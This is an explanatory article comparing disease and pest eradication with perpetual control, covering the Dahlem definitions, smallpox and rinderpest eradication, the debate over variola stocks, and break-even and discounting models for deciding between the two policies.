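# Eradication versus perpetual control in disease, pest and invasive species management

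## What control, elimination, eradication and extinction mean

Eradication and perpetual control are two long-run policies for dealing with a harmful organism. Eradication means spending heavily for a limited time to remove the organism for good. Perpetual control keeps it at a level people can accept, through measures with no planned end date. Health services face this choice with infectious diseases, and governments, farmers and conservation agencies face it with pests and invasive species, which are species that people have carried outside their natural range and that do harm in the new place.

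With measles, for example, countries can vaccinate each new generation of children for as long as the virus circulates anywhere, or they can try together to stop transmission worldwide, after which vaccination could end. The hope of ending a disease is about as old as vaccination. *Possible Paths to Measles Eradication* quotes Edward Jenner, the pioneer of smallpox vaccine, predicting "the annihilation of the Small Pox" in 1801. Smallpox is still the only human disease that anyone has eradicated, and rinderpest, a cattle plague, is the only animal disease.

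Britain had to make the same choice about the coypu, a South American rodent that weighs up to 8 kg. Baker's *Eradicating Muskrat, Coypu and Mink from Great Britain* dates a first trapping campaign to 1962–65. A committee met in 1977 to advise on what to do next, and a second campaign, from 1981 to 1989, removed the animal from the country. Italy has relied on permanent control of its coypus.

### The Dahlem levels

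The standard vocabulary for these outcomes comes from the Dahlem Workshop on the Eradication of Infectious Diseases, held in March 1997. Dowdle, in *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication*, summarises the five levels the participants agreed on. The levels differ in how far the numbers fall, over what area, and in whether the target is an illness or the infection that causes it. For anyone paying for a programme, the most important column is the one showing whether measures can stop.

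| Level | Meaning | Area | Can measures stop? | Example in 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Disease falls to a locally acceptable level | Local | No | Diarrhoeal diseases |
| Elimination of disease | Cases of the illness fall to zero | A defined area | No | Neonatal tetanus |
| Elimination of infection | Infections with the agent fall to zero | A defined area | No, because the agent could return | Measles, polio |
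| Eradication | Infections fall to zero permanently | The world | Yes | Smallpox |
| Extinction | The agent no longer exists in nature or in any laboratory | Everywhere | Yes, with no stocks left to guard | None |

Neonatal tetanus shows why the participants separated disease from infection. The Carter Center, an American health charity, points out that a country can rid itself of the illness while the microbe is still present. Newborns avoid the illness only because they continue to be protected.

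The World Health Organization (WHO) has kept this scheme almost unchanged. Its current malaria glossary (2025) defines elimination as zero indigenous cases of a given parasite in a defined area, with continued measures to prevent its return, and eradication as a permanent reduction to zero cases worldwide, after which interventions can stop. WHO's *Generic framework for control, elimination and eradication of neglected tropical diseases* (2016) describes elimination as "a status that must be sustained". A country that has eliminated a disease may have as few cases as it would after eradication, but it still has to pay to keep the disease out.

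### Thresholds, reservoirs and reinvasion

A campaign can bring an infection to zero without protecting everyone. The reason lies in the basic reproduction number, R0, which is the average number of new infections that one case causes in a fully susceptible population. If a share p of the population is immune, one case causes on average only R0(1 − p) new infections, a quantity that epidemiologists call the effective reproduction number. The infection dwindles when that number is below 1. Solving R0(1 − p) < 1 for p gives the immunity threshold:

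p > 1 − 1/R0

For an infection with an R0 of 5, the threshold is 1 − 1/5, or 80%. With exactly 80% of people immune, each case causes an average of one new infection instead of five, so the number of cases holds steady. At 90% the effective reproduction number is 0.5, so 100 cases lead to 50, and those to 25. At 85% it is 0.75, and *Towards the endgame and beyond* puts the time to elimination at twice as long as at 0.5, other things being equal.

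The formula gives the share of people who must be immune, rather than the share who must be vaccinated. With a vaccine that protects 95% of recipients, health workers would have to vaccinate about 84% of the population to make 80% immune. The formula also assumes that people mix evenly, but a cluster of unvaccinated households can keep an infection going in a country where average immunity is above the threshold.

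The threshold also helps to explain why measures must continue after elimination. Vaccines, bed nets and insecticides lower the effective number but do not change R0. If a country stops using them while the infection survives abroad, the effective number rises back above 1, and one infected traveller may restart transmission. For an animal pest, the corresponding condition is that trappers remove animals faster than the survivors replace them. This is hard with coypus, which by Baker's figures produce a litter every four to five months.

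An organism may also survive in a reservoir, a host population or place that the campaign does not reach. Wild animals are the obvious example, but a reservoir can also lie inside the people a campaign is treating. *Plasmodium vivax*, one of the malaria parasites, can stay dormant in the liver, usually for three weeks to a year, and then infect the blood again. Weeds similarly survive as seeds in the soil. Robertson, Genovesi and colleagues (2011), in *Eradication, Containment, Management and Restoration*, single out dormant life stages as a reason some species are particularly hard to eradicate. The Dahlem participants thought eradication much more feasible where an agent needs humans to complete its life cycle, but they did not consider an independent reservoir an absolute barrier if an effective tool could reach it.

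Reinvasion is a separate problem, in which the organism returns from outside after a campaign has cleared its whole area. Better traps or drugs inside the area may limit the damage, but they do not remove the risk of return. Only distance, a barrier or successful campaigns in neighbouring areas reduce the number of arrivals.

### Can eradication be regional?

People have long disagreed about whether a place that is open to reinvasion can count as having eradicated anything. The disagreement ran through WHO's malaria eradication campaign of the 1950s and 1960s, which never had an agreed definition of eradication and left out most of Africa. *How absolute is zero?*, by Cohen, Moonen and colleagues, describes the positions. Cockburn held that nobody had eradicated a pathogen "so long as a single member" of the species survived, a standard the Dahlem scheme calls extinction. Others would have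 settled for a level at which malaria was no longer an important public health problem, which is control. Andrews and Langmuir took a position in between, requiring only that transmission had ceased within a specified area.

Soper, a chief advocate of a global campaign, defined eradication as a state in which the disease could not occur even if all preventive measures stopped. For a single state or country, he accepted the same definition with the qualification "unless reintroduction occurs". Cockburn rejected this qualification. He called regional eradication "a basically unstable situation" and considered a programme to be control if measures had to stay in place to keep the disease out. Fenner, a historian of smallpox eradication, later called the phrase "regional eradication" an oxymoron.

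The malaria record only partly supports Cockburn. Cohen and colleagues (2010) count 24 countries that eliminated malaria during the campaign and were still free of it. Most were islands or shared a border with another country that had succeeded. These countries still had occasional outbreaks from imported infections, so Cockburn was right that the risk never went away. But elimination was much more stable than he expected, at least where geography helped.

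The disagreement had practical consequences. Cohen and colleagues cite a 1960 account of malaria programmes that took "zero cases" literally and sprayed for longer than necessary. According to that account, the principle was that cases should be too few to restart transmission, or that surveillance teams should be able to find and treat them in time.

In June 1998, a year after Dahlem, a small group that included Dowdle met in Atlanta and reconsidered the definitions. The *Post-Conference Small Group Report*, published by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, records a proposal to consider dropping the term "elimination". The group argued that the distinction from eradication is hard to convey, that the two words are synonyms in many languages, and that officials had begun to speak loosely of eliminating a disease "as a public health problem". Eradication would mean the absence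 of the agent in nature in a defined area, and measures could stop once there was no risk of importation. This amounted to regional eradication, and the group acknowledged that participants at Dahlem had found that term contradictory.

The proposal was not adopted, but the terms are indeed used loosely. *Elimination and eradication goals for communicable diseases* (Khawar, Donovan and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 55 strategy documents and found nine different goals covering 27 infectious conditions. Six of the nine were forms of control by the Dahlem definitions, including "elimination as a public health problem", which for leprosy means fewer than one case per 10,000 people. The world met that target in 2000, yet evidence suggests that some countries that reached it now detect only half of their cases. Khawar and colleagues worry that such terms create a false sense of success and lead governments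 to move money elsewhere. They want "eradication" to refer only to the whole world, the opposite of what the Atlanta group proposed.

### How ecologists use the words

People who manage pests and invasive species have never accepted that restriction. *Eradication of Australia's vertebrate pests* (2020) defines eradication as the complete and permanent removal of every wild population from a defined area by a fixed date. The area can be a continent or a single small island. A campaign with no end point counts as "de facto continuing control", even if its managers call it eradication. The European Union's law on invasive species, *Regulation (EU) No 1143/2014* (2014), applies the word even to the removal of a single population.

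The law also defines two lesser aims. Population control keeps numbers as low as possible where eradication is not feasible. Containment creates barriers to reduce the risk of a population spreading beyond the area it has invaded. Robertson and colleagues give the example of efforts to keep raccoon dogs from spreading into Scandinavia. In one form of containment, managers maintain a zone at the edge of the range where animals may turn up but never settle. Robertson and colleagues note that the country doing the containment may pay mainly for the benefit of its neighbours.

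The narrower unit makes sense because a rat population on a remote island may have no regular contact with any other, so its removal can be final in a way that clearing measles from one city cannot. The ecological definition includes the word "permanent", but on a connected landmass removal often can't be guaranteed to last. Robertson and colleagues concede that permanent eradication across the whole of Europe is rarely achievable and that new incursions may need continuing management, a situation an epidemiologist would call elimination.

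### Three hard cases

Smallpox no longer infects anyone, but the variola virus that causes it still exists. Two laboratories hold it with international authorisation, CDC in Atlanta and VECTOR in Russia's Novosibirsk region. In 2002 the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, authorised the "further, temporary" retention of the stocks (*Smallpox eradication*, 2002), and both laboratories still hold them. Under a 2007 resolution WHO must inspect both sites every two years, and WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* list visits to VECTOR in November 2025 and to CDC in April and May 2026. At CDC, WHO (2026) found nothing that required immediate corrective action. By the Dahlem definitions this is eradication without extinction, because the test for eradication concerns infections in the world. WHO's 2016 wording is stricter and requires "no more risk of reintroduction", a condition that the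 stored virus arguably fails. Under either definition, a small guard cost remains, meaning yearly spending that continues after success.

Suppose a team has killed every rat on one island, but rats still thrive on another within swimming distance. Ecologists would say the team has eradicated rats from the first island. In the Dahlem vocabulary, the result is closer to elimination, because someone must keep checking the shore for new arrivals. If rats swim across every few years, even the ecologists' use of "eradication" becomes doubtful, and the work starts to look like control with long gaps between rounds of killing.

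A country can have no malaria of its own even though the disease is common in a neighbouring country. WHO certifies a country as malaria-free if it has had no local transmission for at least three consecutive years and has a surveillance system and a programme to prevent reintroduction. WHO's *World Malaria Day 2026* (2026) reports 47 certified countries. Travellers still bring the parasite into these countries, and mosquitoes can pass it on.

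Cohen and colleagues calculate how many local malaria cases result from imported ones. If Rc is the reproduction number with control measures in place, each imported case leads on average to Rc local cases, then Rc² in the next round, then Rc³, and so on. When Rc is below 1, the total is Rc/(1 − Rc). A country with an Rc of 0.25 and 1,000 imported cases a year should therefore expect about 333 local cases a year, although malaria would die out there if the imports stopped. About 250 of these would be "introduced" cases, caught directly from an imported one, which WHO's definition of elimination allows. The other 83 or so would be further down the chain of transmission and would count as indigenous, so the country would miss the target of zero. Cohen and colleagues conclude that places with heavy traffic from malarious neighbours cannot reach a literal zero, and they propose a separate category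 for them, "controlled non-endemic malaria".

### What a permanent cost is worth today

In each of these cases somebody pays every year, whether for inspections, traps or clinics. To compare a bill that never ends with a campaign that costs a great deal once, economists convert both into present value, the amount that a future sum is worth today. The conversion depends on a discount rate, r, the yearly rate at which future money loses weight against present money. A cost c that falls due in t years has a present value of c/(1 + r)^t. Adding up these terms for every year from next year onwards gives a simple result:

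c/(1 + r) + c/(1 + r)² + c/(1 + r)³ + … = c/r

Control that costs c every year forever has a present value of c/r, because a deposit of that size earning interest at rate r would pay out c a year without shrinking. If trapping costs £1 million a year, perpetual trapping has a present value of £25 million at a discount rate of 4% and £50 million at 2%. Suppose an eradication campaign cost £35 million at the outset, was certain to work and required no guarding against reinvasion afterwards. It would be more expensive than perpetual trapping at 4%, but less expensive at 2%.

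The choice of discount rate matters so much because the benefits of eradication last so long. At 4%, benefits more than 50 years away make up about 14% of the total; at 2%, they make up about 37%. There is no consensus on which rate suits a benefit that lasts for ever, or on whether lives saved in the next century should count for less than lives saved now. Dowdle reports that it was unclear to the Dahlem participants "whether and how to discount future effects".

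## Smallpox and the conditions that make eradication possible

Unlike the £35 million campaign in that example, no real campaign is certain to work, and many diseases cannot be eradicated with the tools now available. The Dahlem participants settled on three main indicators that a disease is eradicable. First, health workers must have an effective way to interrupt transmission. Second, they must have practical diagnostic tools that can detect any level of infection that could lead to further spread. Third, the agent must need humans to complete its life cycle, have no other vertebrate reservoir, and not multiply in the environment.

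Dowdle also cautions that a disease that now looks impossible to eradicate may become a candidate if researchers find a better tool. He adds that success in one country shows only that a method can work, because a method that depends on good sanitation or strong health services may fail elsewhere.

### How smallpox met the indicators

Smallpox was a viral disease that people caught by breathing in the virus, usually during close contact with a patient. *Smallpox* (Breman, 2021) puts the death rate at 30% for the severe form, variola major, and below 5% for the milder variola minor. Henderson, who had directed the eradication campaign, co-wrote *Lessons and Benefits* (Fenner, Henderson and colleagues, 1988), a chapter of the campaign's official history. The chapter lists the features that made eradication easier and calls the combination unique among human infections.

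The virus had no known animal reservoir and no long-term human carriers, and one attack gave a survivor essentially lifelong immunity. Ruling out an animal reservoir took some work. In the early 1970s, laboratories in the Netherlands and the Soviet Union reported viruses, apparently from animals, that they could not distinguish from variola. An animal reservoir could have reinfected people after the last human case. *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, another chapter of the same history, records that these viruses turned out to be laboratory contaminants.

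Smallpox was unusually easy to diagnose. Villagers and even schoolchildren could recognise the rash, and only people with a rash passed the infection on. Polio, by contrast, spreads largely through people who never look ill. Smallpox also left pockmarks on the face, so investigators could later work out where it had been.

Recognising a smallpox case was easier than getting it reported. The Center for Global Development, a US think tank, notes that around 1959 health services reported as few as one case in 100. Some countries counted only patients who reached large city hospitals. In Brazil, teams that investigated a reported case found on average 50 more.

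The vaccine, made from vaccinia, a related virus, gave strong protection for at least 10 to 20 years. But Breman reports that in 1967 no more than 10% of the vaccine used in endemic countries, where smallpox circulated continuously, met WHO standards. In West and Central Africa and in India, vaccinators had given more doses than there were people, yet epidemics continued. Freeze-drying largely solved the quality problem. Properly made freeze-dried vaccine worked in at least 95% of people vaccinated for the first time, even after six to nine months without refrigeration. A cheap two-pronged needle, which held a drop of vaccine between its points, replaced instruments that had often damaged the skin and caused infections.

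### From mass vaccination to surveillance and containment

In 1959, the World Health Assembly adopted the goal of eradicating smallpox. The plan was to vaccinate 80% of the population in each endemic country within four or five years. Fenner and colleagues say the 80% figure had no scientific basis, but it was close to the level of immunity needed to stop transmission. Cohen (2019), in *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, cites an R0 of about 3.5 to 6 for smallpox, which gives an immunity threshold of 71% to 83% by the formula 1 − 1/R0.

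In 1964 a WHO expert committee raised the vaccination target to 100% after noticing that smallpox persisted in parts of India where the number of vaccinations equalled 80% or more of the population. But field studies in India had already shown that far fewer people were protected, because much of the vaccine was weak and vaccinators kept returning to those who were easiest to reach.

High vaccination coverage did not always stop smallpox either. A 1969 survey in Central Java found that more than 95% of people had been vaccinated, yet the region recorded over 1,700 cases that year, nearly all among unvaccinated people. Five per cent of its population of 23 million is more than a million people, enough to keep the virus spreading wherever they lived in clusters.

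The alternative was surveillance and containment, also called ring vaccination, in which teams look for cases and concentrate vaccination around them. Parts of the idea were old, and Sharma, Sharma and Singh (2024), in *Etymologia*, trace it to earlier practices including the Leicester Method of 1877, under which the English town relied on prompt notification, isolation and quarantine.

Breman describes how the method worked in the smallpox campaign. When a team heard of a suspected case from a clinic, a rumour or a village search, it isolated the patient at or near home, supplied food and hired a guard to stay day and night until the scabs had fallen off. It then traced and vaccinated everyone in contact with the patient since the illness began, followed by the residents of neighbouring houses and of villages within 5 km, using maps and household lists to check that nobody was missed. Meanwhile,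 the team alerted health officials where the patient had probably caught the disease and anywhere the patient had visited since, so that they could look for earlier and later cases in the chain.

Containment could succeed below the mass-immunity threshold because it reduced transmission in a second way. Suppose that R0 is 5 and 60% of people are immune. Each case then leads to 5 × 0.4 = 2 new cases on average, and the disease spreads. If a team finds patients early enough to prevent 60% of those infections, each case leads to only 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, and the disease dies out, even though the threshold for vaccination alone is 80%. In general, if containment prevents a share c of the infections that would otherwise occur, the condition for decline is:

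R0(1 − p)(1 − c) < 1

A large c was achievable because of how smallpox spread. Patients usually infected very few people, nearly all of them through face-to-face contact, so cases were clustered. Transmission in markets and schools was uncommon. About two weeks passed between one case and the next in a chain, which gave teams time to act. Fenner and colleagues calculate that a single chain therefore produced at least 25 to 50 cases a year, so a country with 500 cases had no more than 10 to 20 chains to break. In most countries transmission also fell sharply for part of the year, and an outbreak stopped during those months could not seed the next epidemic.

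WHO's 1967 plan included both mass vaccination and surveillance, but its planners expected that the worst-affected countries would at first have too many cases to investigate them all. Work in eastern Nigeria in 1967 and in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu in 1968 showed that small teams could stop transmission quickly. Most national directors were slow to accept this. In 1972 staff at WHO headquarters proposed ending mass vaccination. Fenner and colleagues later called this position "extreme and simplistic" but thought it necessary at the time to change national strategies. By 1977 some WHO advisers regarded mass vaccination as heresy, whatever the local need.

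How much mass vaccination contributed to smallpox eradication is still disputed. Fenner and colleagues concluded that it stopped smallpox on its own, or probably would have, in South America and most African countries, but was not enough in densely populated Bangladesh, India, Indonesia and Pakistan. Pennington (2021), in *Herd immunity*, rejects the claim that eradication shows the success of a herd immunity policy, pointing out that India had 88,114 cases in 1973 despite having reached the 80% goal. Given the findings for South America and Africa, this goes too far as a judgement on the whole campaign. Even in India, Indonesia and Pakistan, more than three-quarters of people were already fully or partly immune, which helped containment because each patient had fewer people left to infect.

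### The campaign from 1967 to 1980

The 1959 decision had come with very little money or staff, and progress was limited for seven years. In 1966 the Assembly approved, by a very narrow margin, a budget of $2.4 million for the first year of an intensified programme. WHO's Director-General expected the programme to fail and, according to Cohen, wanted an American in charge so that the United States would be blamed rather than WHO. Smallpox was then infecting an estimated 10 to 15 million people a year and killing 1.5 to 2 million.

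| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 1967 | The intensified programme begins, with smallpox endemic in 31 countries and territories |
| June 1970 | Last cases in western and central Africa |
| April 1971 | End of endemic smallpox in the Americas |
| 1972 | Transmission stops in Indonesia and Afghanistan |
| September 1973 | Intensified campaigns start in the last five endemic countries: Bangladesh, India, Nepal, Pakistan and Ethiopia |
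| 1974–1975 | Transmission stops in Pakistan, then in the other three Asian countries |
| August 1976 | Teams contain the last outbreak in Ethiopia |
| October 1977 | Last natural case, in Somalia |
| May 1980 | The World Health Assembly declares smallpox eradicated |

Progress was uneven. Bangladesh, then East Pakistan, had stopped transmission in 1970, but refugees brought the virus back after the war of independence. An epidemic spread through Botswana after travellers brought the disease from South Africa. In India, a single railway station, Tatanagar, was the source of dozens of cases elsewhere. More than 100,000 workers eventually searched the country for cases, first village to village and later house to house. Ethiopia had few roads and a civil war, so teams used helicopters. Refugees from the fighting then carried the virus into Somalia.

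Money was still short near the end. In February 1976, when Ethiopia was the only country with known cases, Henderson wrote that WHO could not pay for the programme there beyond April or May. Fenner and colleagues think that eradication came close to failing in several countries, and that political luck often decided the outcome.

Some teams also used force. Cohen quotes Stanley Music, an epidemiologist who worked in Bangladesh: "When they locked their doors, we broke down their doors and vaccinated them." Such methods were controversial even then. The pressure to override refusals is peculiar to eradication, because a refusal that would hardly matter in a control programme can allow the last chain of infection to continue.

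Countries would stop vaccinating only if they believed the virus was gone. International commissions of scientists therefore visited 63 countries, each at least two years after its last known infection, to judge whether local surveillance would have detected any remaining smallpox. The commissioners could ask for more searches if they were not satisfied. A global commission then reviewed the worldwide evidence before the Assembly declared smallpox eradicated.

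### What it cost and what it saved

International donors and WHO spent $98 million on eradicating smallpox between 1967 and 1979, about twice the original forecast. Endemic countries spent another $200 million or so. Saloni Dattani, in Works in Progress' *How the world wiped out smallpox for under two billion dollars* (2026), puts the total at less than $2 billion in today's money, about the cost of a dozen miles of American interstate highway.

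Fenner and colleagues estimate that in 1967 smallpox was costing the world more than $1,350 million a year. Industrialised countries accounted for about $350 million, mainly for vaccinating their own people and checking travellers. Developing countries spent about $50 million on vaccination and more than $20 million on patients. The remaining $1,000 million or so was lost production, mostly from early deaths. Fenner and colleagues extrapolated this last figure from Indian data that they called sketchy.

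Even without that item, the yearly cost was about $420 million, more than the cost of the whole 13-year campaign. The savings since eradication are an eradication dividend, meaning the damage and control costs that eradication prevents. By one estimate, the United States, the largest donor, saves the equivalent of all its contributions every 26 days.

Some of these savings came before eradication. The United States stopped recommending routine vaccination in 1971, while smallpox was still endemic in East Africa and the Indian subcontinent, because the chance of importing a case had become very small. The vaccine's risks had also become harder to justify because no one in the country was catching smallpox. In 1968, the vaccine caused complications that needed medical attention in about 8,000 Americans, nine of whom died.

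### Rinderpest and yellow fever

Rinderpest, a measles-related viral disease of cattle and buffalo, was the second disease to be eradicated, after smallpox. It reached Britain from continental Europe in 1865 and killed at least 420,000 cattle there. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Organisation for Animal Health declared it eradicated in 2011.

According to Pennington, the decisive tool against rinderpest was a vaccine that gave lifelong immunity after one dose, protected against every variant and had no known adverse effects. A heat-stable version lasted 30 days without refrigeration, so vaccinators could take it to remote herds. Pennington regards rinderpest as the only infection eradicated by herd immunity.

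For rinderpest, the Dahlem indicator about hosts has to refer to cattle instead of humans. Wild buffalo and antelope also caught the disease, but it died out among them once vaccination had cleared it from nearby cattle. This fits the Dahlem view that a campaign can succeed despite a second host if the agent cannot persist in that host on its own.

Yellow fever can persist in wild monkeys, but this was not known when the Rockefeller Foundation, an American charity, began a campaign against the disease in 1918. Doctors believed that the virus circulated only between people and one species of mosquito, *Aedes aegypti*, which breeds in water containers around houses. The plan was to remove the mosquito's breeding places in the main cities. Smaller towns had too few susceptible people to sustain the infection, so it would die out there on its own. One port after another became free of the disease.

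In the early 1930s Soper, who would later champion malaria eradication, and his colleagues investigated a yellow fever outbreak in rural Brazil where there was no *Aedes aegypti*. The virus was circulating among forest monkeys, carried by other mosquitoes, and people caught it when they worked in or near the forest. Clearing *Aedes aegypti* from the cities had protected millions of people, but it could not end the disease.

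An effective yellow fever vaccine followed later in the 1930s. It made perpetual control much easier but did not make eradication possible, because no one could vaccinate the monkeys or rid whole forests of mosquitoes. Fenner and colleagues rated the prospects of eradicating yellow fever, or any other disease with an animal reservoir, as "nil given present technology". The eradication of rinderpest showed that this was too sweeping, but it still holds for yellow fever.

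### What was left to guard

The last people to catch smallpox, Janet Parker and her mother, were infected after the last natural case. Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, worked on the floor above a laboratory that held the virus. She fell ill in August 1978 and died the following month, while her mother survived. How the virus reached Parker remains disputed, but her death showed that any laboratory holding it could restart transmission. Over the next few years, laboratories elsewhere destroyed their samples or handed them over, leaving only the two authorised repositories in the United States and Russia.

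The argument over whether to destroy those stocks as well has lasted for more than four decades. Those who want to keep them hope to learn more about how the virus evolved and how it interacts with the immune system. They also want to be prepared for an outbreak from an unknown source. Asher (2026), in *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*, recalls that staff at a Maryland laboratory found six vials from the 1950s in 2014. Supporters of destruction reply that scientists already have the full genome sequence and that manufacturers can make vaccine without variola. A review that WHO commissioned in 2010 concluded that the stocks serve no essential public health purpose.

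Governments have also disagreed on the question. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that at the 2011 World Health Assembly the European Union, Canada and China were among those in favour of postponing a decision. Some 20 countries, including Iran, Malaysia, Thailand and Zimbabwe, strongly opposed the delay and demanded immediate destruction.

Advances in synthetic biology have since complicated the dispute. WHO (2019) reports that the Assembly asked its advisers to review the need for live virus given these advances. Destroying the known stocks would now achieve less than it would have in 1980, because it would not guarantee extinction if a laboratory could recreate variola. This could be a reason to keep the virus for work on treatments, or a sign that the stocks have become less necessary.

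As of late 2026, there is no agreed date for destroying the stocks. The Assembly has repeatedly deferred the decision while allowing research under conditions. WHO's Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research has overseen all work with the live virus since 1999. Its *Summary report of the 24th and 25th meetings* (2024) gives the purpose of this research as developing countermeasures in case smallpox returns naturally, accidentally or deliberately. The People's Health Movement, a network of health activists, continues to call for the stocks to be destroyed.

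The other continuing expense is the vaccine reserves that WHO and some governments keep because immunity has been disappearing from the population. Nearly every country ended routine vaccination by the early 1980s, so most people alive today have never had the vaccine, and most of those who have were vaccinated more than 40 years ago. An escaped virus would therefore spread much more easily now than in 1978. Restarting vaccination as a precaution would carry medical risks. After the attacks of 2001, the United States vaccinated more than 400,000 military personnel, and 37 developed heart inflammation or an irregular heartbeat.

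The end of smallpox vaccination also removed some protection against mpox, a related disease that people can catch from animals in parts of Africa. Investigators in the 1970s correctly judged that mpox did not seriously threaten smallpox eradication. WHO's *Global initiative launched to improve access to mpox vaccines* (2026) reports 190,683 confirmed cases and 529 deaths in 145 countries and territories between January 2022 and July 2026. Many governments drew on their smallpox countermeasures to respond, and in August 2026 international agencies launched a separate global stockpile of mpox vaccine.

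## When eradication is worth more than perpetual control

Smallpox eradication was clearly worth its cost in hindsight, but nobody could be sure of that in 1967. Anyone considering an eradication campaign has to weigh a large cost now, and the risk of failure, against savings that last as long as the organism stays away. Simple algebra gives the minimum probability of success that would make the attempt worthwhile.

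### The break-even probability

Suppose control costs c a year and leaves damage, such as illness or lost crops, valued at d a year. If control continues forever, the present value of the total cost is (c + d)/r, where r is the discount rate.

An eradication attempt costs K, on top of the control that would have continued anyway, and succeeds with probability p. After a success, the only remaining expense is a guard cost of g a year, with a present value of g/r. After a failure, control resumes at a cost of (c + d)/r, and the attempt may also cause further harm, F. For instance, the organism may have become resistant to the drugs or poisons, or people may have lost immunity while cases were rare. The best-known case of a large F is the malaria eradication campaign, which had cost more than $2 billion by the time it failed, according to Miller, Barrett and Henderson in *Control and Eradication*.

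The expected cost of an attempt is therefore:

K + p(g/r) + (1 − p)[(c + d)/r + F]

The attempt is the better choice if this is less than (c + d)/r, the cost of perpetual control. Writing B for (c + d − g)/r, the condition simplifies to:

pB > K + (1 − p)F

B is the eradication dividend in present value, after subtracting the guard cost. The left side is the dividend multiplied by the chance of getting it. On the right are the cost of the attempt, which is certain, and the extra harm multiplied by the chance of failure. Solving for p gives:

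p > (K + F)/(B + F)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. If K is larger than B, it exceeds 100%, so even certain success would not justify the attempt.

Suppose c is 40, d is 60, g is 10, K is 600 and F is 200, all in millions of dollars. Success would cut the yearly cost from 100 to 10, saving 90 a year. At a discount rate of 5%, the dividend is 90/0.05 = 1,800, so the break-even probability is 800/2,000, or 40%. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

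| Change to the example | Dividend (B) | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,800 | 40% |
| Discount rate of 2% | 4,500 | 17% |
| Discount rate of 10% | 900 | 73% |
| No extra harm after failure (F = 0) | 1,800 | 33% |
| Much greater harm after failure (F = 1,000) | 1,800 | 57% |
| Guarding costs as much as control did (g = 40) | 1,200 | 57% |
| 5% yearly chance that the organism returns | 900 | 73% |

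Changing only the discount rate moves the answer from 17% to 73%. Two officials who agree on every fact about an organism and on the odds of removing it could still reach opposite decisions because one gives less weight to the distant future.

The last row allows for the possibility that success does not last. Suppose that after each year of freedom there is a chance h that the organism returns and control has to resume. The saving in year t then arrives with probability (1 − h)^(t − 1), and the discounted savings add up to:

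B = (c + d − g)/(r + h)

A yearly risk of return therefore reduces the dividend exactly as a higher discount rate would. With r and h both at 5%, the break-even probability is 73%, the same as with a discount rate of 10% and no risk of return. Better guarding can then be worth a good deal. If doubling the guard cost from 10 to 20 reduced h from 5% to 1%, the dividend would rise from 900 to about 1,330.

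The formula treats the campaign as instantaneous, although real ones take years. If the result came only after ten years, with control continuing in the meantime, the break-even probability in the original example would rise from 40% to about 59%. The formula also assumes that c and d never change, but a cheaper drug or better housing could reduce the burden of control, and growing trade or population could increase it.

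Failure is rarely as complete as the formula implies. A campaign that doesn't reach zero cases may still leave fewer than before, so F could be negative. If researchers are likely to produce a better vaccine within a few years, waiting may be wiser than an attempt that only just breaks even today. Managers can also raise p by spending more, so K and p are not independent.

Finally, the formula assumes a single decision-maker who pays all the costs, collects all the benefits and cares only about the average outcome. This may be nearly true for an island owned by one government, but it is not true for an infectious disease, because the costs and benefits fall on millions of people in many countries.

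### Why very high control is rarely the best policy

The calculation so far takes the level of control as given, but governments can choose it. Barrett (2004) argues in *Eradication versus control* that this choice makes eradication more attractive than it first appears. Eradication is an investment, because it spares future generations both the infection and the vaccinations.

Barrett uses "dividend" more narrowly, for the present value of vaccinations no longer needed. He estimates that, overall, smallpox eradication returned about 450 times the international money spent on it, at a 3% discount rate. By that estimate, even a 1-in-450 chance of success would have justified the spending, if failure had done no extra harm. The exact ratio deserves little weight, since Barrett (2003), in *Global Disease Eradication*, used the same official history and put it at about 90 to 1. With either figure,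 a small chance of success would have been enough to justify the spending.

His more surprising claim is that it can never be best for the world to hold a disease at a very low level forever if eradication is feasible. A simplified version of his 2003 model shows why. Imagine an isolated country where a disease has an R0 of 5, so that the immunity threshold is 80%. Vaccination costs $10 per person per year, and an infection costs $100. If nobody is vaccinated, each person has a 20% chance of infection every year. For the unvaccinated, this risk falls in a straight line as coverage rises, reaching zero at 80%. With a share v of people vaccinated, the average yearly cost per head is:

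10v + 100 × 0.25(0.8 − v)(1 − v)

The first term is the cost of vaccination. The second is the cost of an infection, multiplied by an unvaccinated person's risk of infection and the unvaccinated share of the population. The total is $20 with no vaccination and falls to a minimum of $7.75 at 70% coverage. Above 70%, each extra vaccination costs more than it saves in infections that year. If control had to continue forever, 70% would be the best level, costing $155 per head in present value at a 5% discount rate.

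At 80% coverage the yearly cost is slightly higher, at $8 per head, but the infection dies out and vaccination can end. Even if the country had to keep coverage at 80% for ten years to be sure the infection was gone, the present value of the cost would be only about $62 per head. If it stopped at 79%, it would pay almost $8 per head every year indefinitely, with a present value of about $159, because the infection would persist.

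Eradication is not always worth more than control. If an infection cost $10 instead of $100, the best form of control would be to vaccinate nobody and accept an average loss of $2 a year. The present value of that loss is $40, which is less than the cost of the $62 eradication campaign.

Barrett and Hoel (2007), in *Optimal Disease Eradication*, derive the general result from a dynamic model, in which the amount of infection changes over time. They find that when eradication is feasible, the best programme involves either a low vaccination rate or eradication, never a high rate. Under special conditions, the choice is between eradicating the disease and not vaccinating at all.

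The reasoning depends heavily on being able to stop vaccinating after eradication. Success is certain once coverage is high enough, and g and h in the break-even formula are both zero. If people had to go on being vaccinated after the last case, or if an animal reservoir made eradication impossible, the dividend would disappear and the country in the example would do best to stay at 70% coverage.

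The example also assumes that reaching the last unvaccinated households costs no more than reaching the first, which is often false. If the final percentage points require teams to work in a war zone, K may be large enough to justify stopping short of eradication. These models also assume that the decision-maker can act for everyone at risk. A rich country that has eliminated measles cannot end its vaccination programme by vaccinating a few more of its children, because the virus survives elsewhere. Permanent high coverage may be the best it can do alone, even though this is a poor outcome for the world.

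For this reason Barrett considers diseases that rich countries have already eliminated to be prime candidates for global eradication. He also sees a case for acting quickly against a new disease, because the campaign needs to reach fewer people when few have caught it. Eradication may therefore be worthwhile in the first months but not once the disease is established. His example is SARS, the severe respiratory disease that spread internationally in 2003.

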